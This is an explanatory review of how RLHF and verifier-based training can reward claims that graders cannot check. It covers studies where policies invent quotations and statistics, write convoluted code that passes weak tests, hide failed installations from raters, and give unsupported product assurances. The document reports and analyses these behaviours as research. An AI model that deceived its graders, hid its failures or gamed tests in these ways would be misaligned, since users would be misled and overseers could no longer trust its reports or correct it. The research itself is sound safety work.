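# Optimization pressure toward claims that graders cannot check

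## What a grader can and cannot check

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It then writes answers, a grader scores each one, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic test. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. No grader can check everything, so it is an open question whether training on a grader's rewards moves a policy toward correct claims or toward claims the grader cannot check.

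In code review, a policy reads a program and writes a critique, a text that points out errors in another output. The policy might report that a function crashes on an empty list. A grader can check this by running the function on an empty list, and if it returns normally, the report is wrong and gets no reward. The policy could instead write that the design "feels fragile". No test can refute this remark, so a grader who finds it sensible will reward it whether or not the design has a flaw.

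Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) set up a similar choice in *Honesty Is a Race*. Their models judged short Python functions. One function returns the nth term of an arithmetic progression, and a faulty copy of it subtracts 2 from n instead of 1. A model can answer "buggy" and supply an input that exposes the fault, such as first term 1, step 2 and n = 5. The original returns 9 and the faulty copy returns 7, so a program can confirm the answer. A program cannot confirm the verdict "correct" in this way, because passing tests does not show that a function has no faults. If training rewards an unproved "correct", it also rewards the model for giving that verdict on every buggy program that the tests miss. Which verdict the model comes to favor over a training run depends on the reward for each and on how often its counterexamples succeed.

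### How a grade changes the model

The best-known form of such training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The instruction-following model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and an algorithm adjusts the instruction-following model toward higher scores. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". The scores reflect what raters liked, which is only partly what developers wanted.

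A developer can also skip the human ratings and prompt a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the answers. Where an exact mechanical test exists, the developer can use a checker, such as a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, runs code against tests or validates a formal proof. Training on a checker's verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy writes several answers to each of many questions, the algorithm makes the accepted ones more likely, and the cycle repeats on the same questions. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists final answers in mathematics and unit tests in code as cases where exact checkers exist. Proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers lack such checkers, and practitioners use learned rewards for them.

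Even when claims can be checked, graders make different kinds of mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones, the kind of mistake that happens when a right answer comes in an unexpected format. An LLM judge on the same problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers, which is its false positive rate. False positives matter more here than wrongly rejected answers because they reward the policy for being wrong, instead of only withholding a reward it should have received.

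In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm, the policy writes a group of answers to one question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then raises the probability of answers above the average and lowers the probability of those below it. Whether an answer is true affects this calculation only through the grader's verdict. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) expresses the same point as a sum. If a grader never rejects a correct output, the probability that it accepts an output equals the probability that the output is correct plus the probability that the output is an error the grader accepts. Training maximizes this sum, which can rise through more correct outputs or more accepted errors.

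The same problem arises when the graders are people. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes raters who see only part of what happened. In one example, an assistant tries to install software, the installation fails, and the assistant redirects the error message so that the user never sees it. A rater who assumes that a clean log means success prefers it to a log with a visible error. Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that RLHF on such ratings favors the policy whose work looks best given what the rater can observe, even if another policy does better work.

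The harm from a grader's mistakes depends on their pattern. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which correlate with some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. Random errors mostly slow learning down, because no way of writing triggers them. In one experiment from their survey, a checker for arithmetic tasks was given a systematic flaw that made it wrongly accept answers containing the word "python". The trained model ended up right 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Vagueness could be a similar trigger if the grader accepts vague remarks more readily than specific wrong ones and the policy writes vague remarks often enough for training to reinforce them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward in this way without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse.

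### Four kinds of output

Discussions of misleading model output often run together four things that a code reviewer's comments can keep apart.

Suppose the policy writes a comment saying that a loop skips the last item of a list when it doesn't. A careful grader could catch the error in thirty seconds by testing the loop on a three-item list. If the grader accepts the comment anyway, the grader was either inattentive or not skilled enough.

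Suppose instead the policy writes that the program will return outdated records once ten thousand people use it at the same time. Somebody with a load-testing rig could find out whether this is true, but a grader with only the source code and five minutes could not. A claim is uncheckable for a particular grader if that grader can neither confirm nor refute it with the time, knowledge and tools they have. A better-equipped grader might be able to check the same claim.

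"The variable names are ugly" is a subjective claim. A grader may or may not share the taste, but there is no fact to check. "This architecture could cause problems some day" is unfalsifiable, because no observation could refute it. Even after ten years without trouble, problems could still appear later. "Feels fragile" is both subjective and unfalsifiable, since it reports an impression and also makes a forecast with no specific failure or date.

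Research on summarization has long made part of this distinction. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) separate output that contradicts its source from output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, a grader who has the article can catch the error. If the summary adds that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the article doesn't mention China, the grader can't use the article to check the claim. Ji and colleagues stress that such additions may well be true and even useful. A grader who can't check a claim lacks information, and should not mark the claim as an error for that reason.

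The question here is whether training increases the share of uncheckable, subjective and unfalsifiable claims in a policy's output, at the expense of correct claims that the grader could have confirmed. False claims that a careful grader could catch raise a related question, on which there is more evidence. For example, in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The model also judged its own answers without an answer key, and Zhou trained it toward the ones it accepted. The share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%.

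Every one of those wrong answers was a number that an answer key could refute, and the judge itself could have refuted most of them. When Zhou prompted it to recompute, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers; when it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. The policy kept making the same type of claim, but its errors became harder to notice. More convincing errors and a drift toward uncheckable claims both come from the gap between what is true and what the grader accepts, but they look different in the outputs and need different fixes. A more careful grader would have stopped Zhou's model, but a reviewer without a load-testing rig cannot check a claim about performance under load just by being more careful.

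The line between claims a grader can check and claims it cannot is not always sharp. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies models that describe images and distinguishes obvious errors from elusive ones. Describing a cloudy sky as "clear and cloudless" is an obvious error. Calling a boat "wooden" when the picture barely shows its material is an elusive one, which a rater with twenty seconds could hardly check. After one model was trained on accuracy alone, human raters detected the errors in its descriptions 60% of the time, down from 70% before. The raters judged only sentences already known to be wrong, so the drop shows that the remaining errors were harder to spot. It does not show whether hard-to-check claims, including true ones, made up a larger share of the descriptions. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a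 related pattern of convincing errors in written justifications. Training on preferences made wrong answers harder for raters to recognize, although accuracy had risen considerably since the start of training.

### The incentive in numbers

A well-meaning grader with fairly good judgment can still favor the worse output. Suppose a policy can write either a specific finding or a vague remark about a program. Its specific findings are right 70% of the time, and the grader can test them, giving a reward of 1 if the test confirms the finding and 0 if it refutes it. The expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Its vague remarks point to a real problem only 40% of the time, but the grader cannot test them and accepts 80% because they sound plausible. The vague remarks therefore have a higher expected reward, 0.8, even though they are right far less often.

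If half the comments in a large group are specific and half are vague, the average reward in that training step is 0.75. Vague comments score 0.05 above that on average and specific ones 0.05 below, so the update makes vague comments slightly more common. Updates push in this direction at every mixture of the two. By the time the policy writes only vague comments, the share of comments that are right has fallen from 55% to 40%, but a developer who watched only the average reward would have seen it rise steadily from 0.75 to 0.80.

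Grader abstention adds a third verdict, "cannot tell", which earns a reward of 0.5 in this example. If the grader returns this verdict for every vague remark, each one earns 0.5, while the specific findings still earn 0.7.

| Comment | Share that is right | Reward with accept or reject only | Reward with "cannot tell" at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific finding | 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Vague remark | 40% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

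The order has reversed, although the grader is no better at judging programs. It only has to return "cannot tell" for some of the remarks it cannot judge. If it does so for a fraction u of the vague remarks and accepts 80% of the others as before, a vague remark receives an average reward of 0.8 − 0.3u, which falls below 0.7 once u exceeds one third. The reward for "cannot tell" also matters, since setting it at 0.75 would leave the vague remark ahead. Developers can also vary the reward for a claim according to how well the grader can check it, a method known as verifiability weighting.

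Grader abstention is easy to confuse with policy abstention, in which the model being trained declines to answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) use the same three rewards for policy abstention: 1 for an answer the grader accepts, 0 for one it rejects, and 0.5 when the model writes "I don't know". Under that scheme, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the grader accepts the model's answers more than half the time. Many training schemes and tests give no credit for "I don't know", and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models keep guessing.

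The calculation assumes the 80% figure and treats the rates as fixed, although they change as the policy improves. Some graders distrust vague remarks and accept few of them, which reverses the incentive. The calculation therefore shows that the effect can happen, but experiments are needed to determine where it occurs.

### What would count as evidence

An experiment to demonstrate the effect would need to count claim types before and after training. Someone would have to sort the claims in the outputs into those the training grader could have checked and those it could not, ideally without knowing which outputs came from the trained model. The count should give shares as well as totals, because a model that writes longer answers makes more claims of every kind. Overall scores are a poor substitute for this count. In one of Yue and Vance's runs, a strict LLM judge rejected eleven of the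 twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions it had never seen, the trained model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. Neither its accuracy nor its overall abstention rate revealed the loss.

A second requirement is a measure of correctness from outside the training loop. Uncheckable claims may be true, so a growing share of them does not by itself show a decline in correctness. Moya and colleagues prove that if the grader is the only source of feedback, the record of rewards, outputs and model updates has the same statistical distribution whether all accepted outputs are correct or some are wrong. Distinguishing the two cases requires extra labels, from an audit or a stronger grader. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting such an outside measure beside the training reward. They also recommend reporting the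 grader's error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, since a grader that did well on early outputs may do badly on late ones.

The third is a control in which the grader can check the claims. Without it, a shift toward vaguer claims could have other causes. The model may have learned how little it knows and be right to claim less, or training may have changed its style for reasons unrelated to the grader's limits. Zhou ran this kind of control for convincing errors, keeping the algorithm and data the same but rewarding the model for matching the answer key instead of for the judge's verdict. When the judge supplied the reward, its approval rose by 14 percentage points while accuracy stayed flat. With the answer key, approval barely moved and accuracy rose by 3 points. For code review, the equivalent would be two training runs that differ only in whether the grader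 can execute the program. If vague remarks become more common only in the run without execution, the likely cause is the grader's inability to check. If they become more common in both, something else is the cause.

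## RLHF on reading comprehension and programming, and the dispute over its results

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a frequently cited paper on this question, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks in which people find errors hard to spot, answering questions about long texts and writing programs. They paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. The trained models won more approval but were hardly more accurate. Wen and colleagues named this "U-Sophistry", for "unintended", meaning that a model becomes better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right without any developer intending it. They contrast it with "I-Sophistry", in which researchers deliberately cause misleading behavior, for example by prompting a model to deceive. In 2026 a second team reported that the reward model in the reading task had never received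 the texts, which changes what the experiment is evidence for.

### The design

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose one and write an argument for it. Several people with no time limit had already settled the right answers, so correctness did not depend on how good the argument sounded. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all its tests.

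The rewards used in training were much weaker than these standards. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one learned from human verdicts on QuALITY answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts.

For programming, there was no large collection of human verdicts. In a pilot study, people checked programs mainly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. Wen and colleagues therefore used a checker that gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simple if many of the policy's programs passed it before training. The checker imitated hurried human evaluators fairly well. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators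 themselves, while true correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

Both policies had about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The reading answers were judged by 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, who had the full passage and three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the policy before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

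An evaluator would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish a QuALITY passage in three minutes, so at best they could search for the lines mentioned in an argument.

### More approval and more missed errors

For each task, the evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions. The table shows how their verdicts changed. The error rate counts all wrong verdicts, including rejections of correct outputs.

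| Training reward | Change in approval | False positive rate, before and after | Error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The rates therefore rose because its wrong answers to the same questions had become harder to recognize, and the rise cannot come from a change in which questions it failed.

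If correctness stayed exactly flat, the changes in approval and error rates show whether the additional approvals went to right or wrong outputs. Approving one more wrong output raises both rates, while approving one more right output raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, the same arithmetic gives about 11 more approvals of wrong answers per hundred outputs and about 5 fewer approvals of right ones. Those evaluators became worse at judging both kinds of answer and ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

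The error rate rose for 71% of the evaluators in the task-specific run, 76% in the general run and 90% in the programming run, so a few credulous people did not drive the result. The programming figure comes from only ten people, and its statistical support is correspondingly weak (p = 0.049). Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the change either.

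Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded true correctness. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose far less. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, since reinforcement learning alone did not have the same effect. The comparison is cleaner for programs than for reading. In the reading control, the reward did not depend on the argument, so the policy was not trained to argue well, and evaluators often chose "unsure". A closer control would have used a grader who knew the story and still rewarded good arguments.

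The only remedy the experiment tested was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier work, a similar probe had detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, with a score of 99.3% where guessing would score 50%. But Wen and colleagues found that even an improved probe did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF run, where errors had become convincing as a side effect of training.

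### What the outputs became

The policy invented evidence before and after training, but its inventions were more persuasive afterward. One question asked what would happen if money were redirected toward open-access journals. Before training, the policy defended the wrong option with general remarks about publishers' savings. After training, it defended the same option with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including names, dates and sums. An evaluator approved this answer, writing that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

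Other arguments quoted real lines from the passage that did not support the answer. In a science-fiction story about beings called the Belphins, the policy wrongly answered that they were an alien race instead of robots. Before training, it quoted a line that an evaluator recognized as irrelevant, but after training it chose lines that another evaluator found sufficient. The arguments also contradicted themselves less often. An evaluator had rejected one early argument because it explained at length why option A was right and then defended B. The flaws that remained after training were more often subtle errors about cause and effect.

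Wrong programs also became harder to catch after training. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterward, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which were not used in training. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. In one pair of programs, the one from before training passed 58.1% of the full APPS tests and the one from after passed only 32.6%. The earlier program was clear enough that the evaluator saw it missed a condition. The later one was too convoluted to follow, so the evaluator wrote three tests and accepted the program when it passed them all.

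Wen and colleagues describe these outputs in enough detail for a reader to sort them by whether a grader could check them, though they did not do so themselves. How an output is sorted depends on which grader is meant.

| Output after training | For the grader used in training | For the human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation or statistic | Uncheckable without the passage | An error they could catch by searching the passage |
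| Genuine line that does not support the answer | Uncheckable without the passage | An error they could catch, but only by reading around the line |
| Program that passes simple tests and fails harder ones | Uncheckable beyond the two tests | An error they could catch with a harder test |
| Tangled code | No effect on the reward | No claim in itself, but it makes errors slower to find |

All of these outputs are objective and falsifiable. An invented quotation, for example, is a definite claim that anyone with the text and enough time can refute. The tasks also left little room for vagueness, because the policy had to choose A or B or submit a program. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about convincing errors.

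It also cannot show a shift from checkable to uncheckable claims in the reading task, because a reward model without the passage could not check any claim about the passage from the start. The reward model could still judge whether an argument contradicted itself, stayed on topic and resembled good arguments from its training data, and the arguments improved in those respects.

### The missing story

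In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) originally meant to build on the experiment. They reran its code for QuALITY with the general reward model and reproduced the pattern from training, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. They also found that each trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

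When Chandna and colleagues looked for the reason, they found that the code gave the policy only the first few hundred tokens of each story. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged about 86–88% of the excerpts too short to determine the right answer, so in most cases the policy could only guess and make its guess sound good. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, which gives some reason to trust its judgment.

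The reward models had even less information, since they received the question, the two options and the policy's response but no part of the story. The task-specific model also had no access to the story while it was trained on human verdicts. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper does not mention this. An appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper does list the reward model's inputs without a passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received an excerpt. A reader could therefore easily take the omission for shorthand.

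Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full story available to both the policy and the reward model. They switched the policy to the newer Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, because Llama 2 could not process texts of that length. They also changed the prompts to require the policy to reason before answering and to instruct the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story word for word. To isolate the effect of the full story, they ran the new model and prompts again with the shortened excerpts and without the story for the reward model.

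| Model and prompts | Access to the story | Accuracy after training | Reward up while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Excerpt for the policy, nothing for the reward model | About 50% | Yes |
| New | Excerpt for the policy, nothing for the reward model | Little above chance | No |
| New | Full story for both | 72% | No |

The policy with full access started at 49%, about what guessing between two options would give. Comparing the last two rows shows that access to the story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. When the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could recognize it, RLHF trained the policy to answer correctly.

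The disappearance of reward hacking is harder to explain. Chandna and colleagues attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text, but their second run contradicts this, because the hacking vanished while the text was still missing. The newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it, but the researchers did not test these two changes separately. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, counting only runs in which the reward rises and accuracy falls. It would exclude a policy whose reward grew while its accuracy stayed at chance, even though the growing reward would not reflect more correct answers in that case either.

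The re-examination has other limits, most of which its authors state. They retrained the model in only one of the three settings, reading with the general reward model, because each run took about three days on eight A100 processors. They did not repeat the human study. The size of the accuracy gain also depends on the starting point. A curve recorded during training begins at 36%, below chance for a two-way choice, and ends at 70%. Some early responses probably reached the length limit before giving an answer, so the distance above 50% is the safer measure of what the policy learned.

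Chandna and colleagues' doubts about the programming task are weaker. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which is plausible, but they did not retrain the policy without the limit. The missing story does not affect this task, where the reward came from running two tests. That reward is enough to explain why the policy learned to write programs that pass simple tests and fail harder ones.

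### The original authors' reply

The original authors answered that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to simulate flawed supervision and test whether it would lead to people being misled. They had not prompted the policy to deceive, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or written a reward for deception, so they still considered the effect on human evaluators unintended. They also defended the set-up as realistic, because common training software cuts off long inputs and people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long text. A reward model without the text was meant to stand in for such people. They conceded that intention is a matter of degree and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

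The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. The study's evaluators had three minutes with the passage, so they could look up a quotation. The reward model could not, so it was a worse checker than the people it was supposed to represent. According to Chandna and colleagues, the lead author explained that the judges in the earlier debate study had also worked without the full story. But those judges had other help, such as an opponent's arguments or a tool that verified quotations.

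The comparison is more accurate in other settings. Wen and colleagues point out that much public preference data comes from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute comparing answers. When such a user asks about an unfamiliar subject and doesn't look anything up, their vote reflects how plausible the answers sound. A reward model trained on these votes has the same weakness, even if its inputs are complete.

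Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They argue that the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the corrected run supports them. The human measurements from 2024 still describe what happened to people who judged these particular policies. In the reading task, they show the effect of using a grader that could not check the answers to train a policy that usually could not find them. They do not show that a grader with the text would have produced the same result.

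### Partial observation in formal terms

The theory of partial observation explains why a grader without the story can reward only plausibility. Lang and colleagues write s for everything that actually happened and o for the part that the rater observes. The rater holds a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability that s′ is what happened, given the observation o. If G(s′) is the true value of s′, the rater scores what they observe by its expected value:

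perceived value = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

The sum runs over everything the rater thinks may have happened. With enough comparisons, this perceived value is what standard RLHF maximizes.

In the QuALITY task, o consists of the question, the options, and the policy's answer and argument, while s also includes the story. Consider an argument that quotes a line in favor of option B. The line may be in the story and B may be right, or the policy may have invented the line and A may be right. Because o is the same in both cases, the reward must be too. Suppose 60% of the arguments that look like this one defend a right answer, so the reward is 0.6. The policy then gains nothing by replacing an invented line with a genuine one, but it gains by switching to a style of argument that defends a right answer 80% of the time, even if its own answer is wrong.

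Lang and colleagues assign values to the outcomes in their example of the assistant that hides a failed installation. The assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install a second package. Success brings the total to 11, and a failure with a visible error brings it to −4. A hidden failure is worse because the user doesn't know about it, so let its total be −9. Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time.

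An assistant that reports its failures has a true value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the rater perceives it correctly. An assistant that hides them has a true value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−9) = 1. When it fails, the rater sees that the driver was installed but sees nothing about the second package. The rater may think the assistant never attempted the second installation, which would be worth 1, or may suspect a hidden failure. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, the silent log is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1 to the rater, compared with −4 for a reported failure. The rater therefore values the assistant that hides its failures at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−1) = 5.

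| Assistant | True value | Perceived value at 20% suspicion | Perceived value at 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports failures | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hides failures | 1 | 5 | 3 |

RLHF selects the assistant that hides failures when the rater's suspicion is 20% and the honest one when it is 60%. The switch comes at 5/(5 + r), where r is the additional harm from hiding a failure. Here r is 5, so the threshold is 50%. In experiments with simulated raters, Lang and colleagues found that the trained policies switched exactly where the formula predicts.

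More suspicion is not always better, as their second example shows. The assistant installs Python and then the NumPy package. A successful NumPy installation normally prints no message, so it looks the same as no installation. The assistant can prove its success by printing a long log, which the user would prefer not to see. Suppose the installation succeeds 90% of the time, success adds 5 to the value of having Python, and the long log subtracts 1. If the rater is more than 70% confident that silence means success, RLHF selects an assistant that skips the installation and still gets credit for it. If the rater is less confident, RLHF selects an assistant that prints the log. The quiet installation is best for the user, but RLHF does not select it at any level of trust, because skipping the work always looks better to the rater.

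The first failure, deceptive inflation, occurs when the policy gains perceived value by making the rater overestimate its work more than the best policy would. The second, overjustification, occurs when the policy reduces the rater's underestimation at the expense of the work itself. Lang and colleagues prove that when each outcome always produces the same observation, at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best and would not have selected the best one.

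The proof uses the fact that a policy's perceived value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The selected policy has a higher perceived value and a lower true value than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have a higher average overestimation or a lower average underestimation than the best policy.

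The two failures reflect opposite incentives, which depend on what the grader assumes about the parts it cannot observe. A trusting rater rewards leaving claims unverifiable, while a distrustful one rewards supplying proof, even if the work suffers. A grader that treated every unsupported quotation as probably false would have discouraged the inventions in the QuALITY runs, but it would also have penalized genuine quotations that it could not confirm.

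The formal model is an imperfect description of RLHF on text. It assumes that raters calculate expected values over complete histories, which no person does. Lang and colleagues also exclude cases in which an AI system tells the rater what happened, as it does when it argues about a story. The QuALITY example fits the model only if the argument itself counts as part of what happened.

Another assumption is that the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. If the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, perceived and true value would be equal on average, even if the rater observed nothing. In the QuALITY example, the grader would stop giving a persuasive style 0.8 as soon as they learned that the policy now used it for both right and wrong answers. The reward models in the experiment were trained on a fixed set of earlier verdicts, so they could not adjust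 this way.

Developers could also try to correct for what the rater cannot observe. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of the software examples, giving the learning algorithm a full description of the simulated rater's beliefs. Standard RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four, while the corrected method found the best policy in three. In the fourth, it still chose a policy that hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages, so no number of these comparisons could show how much the rater valued each case separately. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones in which the rater observes everything, or letting the rater question the policy about what they cannot see, which works only if the policy's answers can be trusted.

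## A shopping assistant trained on customer approval

A shopping assistant has more room to be vague than a policy that must pick an option or submit code. If a customer asks whether a television has an 8K screen and the product data doesn't give the resolution, the assistant can admit that it doesn't know, claim that the screen is 8K, suggest that it probably is, or talk about the vivid colors instead. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants before and after RLHF and recorded the accuracy of their claims and the kinds of misleading language they used. The title borrows a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without concern for whether it is true.

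### A customer who cannot see the product

Liang, Hu and colleagues had built the shopping task, called Marketplace, and trained the models a few months earlier in *RLHS* (2025). Each scenario offers three versions of a product, such as a television or a vacuum cleaner, to a customer who insists on one feature. The assistant has a table listing eight features of each version, with some entries left unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask the assistant about everything else.

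The grader in training was also a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer. It read conversations with the assistants of two stores and chose the store with the more satisfying service. Two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, learned from 10,000 such choices. The simulated customer chose before seeing whether the product had the required feature, so it could not check any claim about that feature.

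For a controlled test, Liang and colleagues took the cheapest version in each of 1,200 scenarios and set the required feature to present, unspecified or absent, which gave 3,600 scenarios. An LLM judge then classified what the assistant claimed about the feature. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF.

| Product data | Assistant claims the feature is present | Assistant is uncertain | Assistant claims it is absent |
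|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The three situations were equally common, so the columns can be averaged. The assistant expressed uncertainty in about a third of its answers before training and about 6% afterward. By this measure, RLHF made it less vague, because the assistant gave a definite yes where it had previously said "not specified". The product data supported 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterward.

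Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF increases unsupported assurances more when the assistant lacks the information than when it has bad news. This holds in percentage points and in odds, the measure they tested. But the proportional increase was larger when the assistant knew the feature was absent, at nearly sixfold compared with fourfold. The two cases differ in what the assistant knows, but the customer could check neither kind of claim, so the comparison does not show whether training favors claims the grader cannot check over claims it can.

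### Four kinds of misleading language

The researchers also used an LLM judge, o3-mini, to check each answer for four kinds of language. The examples come from Marketplace conversations after RLHF.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Persuasive wording without substance | A customer needs an OLED screen. The data does not name the panel type, and the assistant talks of "deeper blacks, more vibrant colors". |
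| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | A customer needs a HEPA filter. The assistant praises the cheapest vacuum cleaner as corded and bagless but omits that its filter type is unspecified. |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | Two televisions "are likely to have HDR capability", although the data does not specify this display feature for either. |
| Unverified claim | A confident assertion without evidence | The assistant claims that all three microwaves have a quick-start button, although the data for one doesn't mention it. |

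One answer can fall into several categories. The assistant also called the vacuum cleaner a popular choice among customers, which the data did not support. It mentioned another model that cost $34 more, but not that the more expensive model had the required filter.

All four categories became more common in Marketplace. Liang and colleagues then tested the policies on two other sets of questions. The first, BullshitEval, which they wrote themselves, has 2,400 scenarios for 100 assistant roles, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser. Each role has six standard questions under four conditions, which differ in how much the assistant knows about strengths and weaknesses. The second set has political questions about opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories.

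| Category | Increase in Marketplace | Increase on BullshitEval | Increase on political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 7.7–9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.4–7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.3–9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 7.7–9.4% | 4.2% |

The BullshitEval results are given as ranges because the paper's text and chart disagree. Liang and colleagues also do not state whether the percentages are percentage points or increases relative to the starting rate. Either way, the effect was much smaller outside Marketplace, and the gap between weasel words and the other categories disappeared or reversed. Because the policies had trained only on Marketplace, the remaining effect means that some of what they learned there carried over to other subjects.

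The researchers also put the political questions to five widely used models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions of political opinion, weasel words appeared in 36% to 83% of the answers, depending on the model. There are no figures from before training to compare these with. Hedging is also often the right response to a contested political question, so a high rate does not by itself indicate evasion.

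### How well people agreed with the labels

To test the judge, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people and gave them 30 BullshitEval conversations. Ten people judged each conversation for each category. They agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

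The judge matched the majority vote in 90% of cases for unverified claims, 83% for weasel words and 70% for the other two. For weasel words, one label was so common that much of the agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.21 for weasel words and 0.80 for unverified claims. The judge always matched the majority when at least 80% of the people agreed, but such clear cases were presumably few. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning before assessing its labels, and accepted them about 90% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced the participants.

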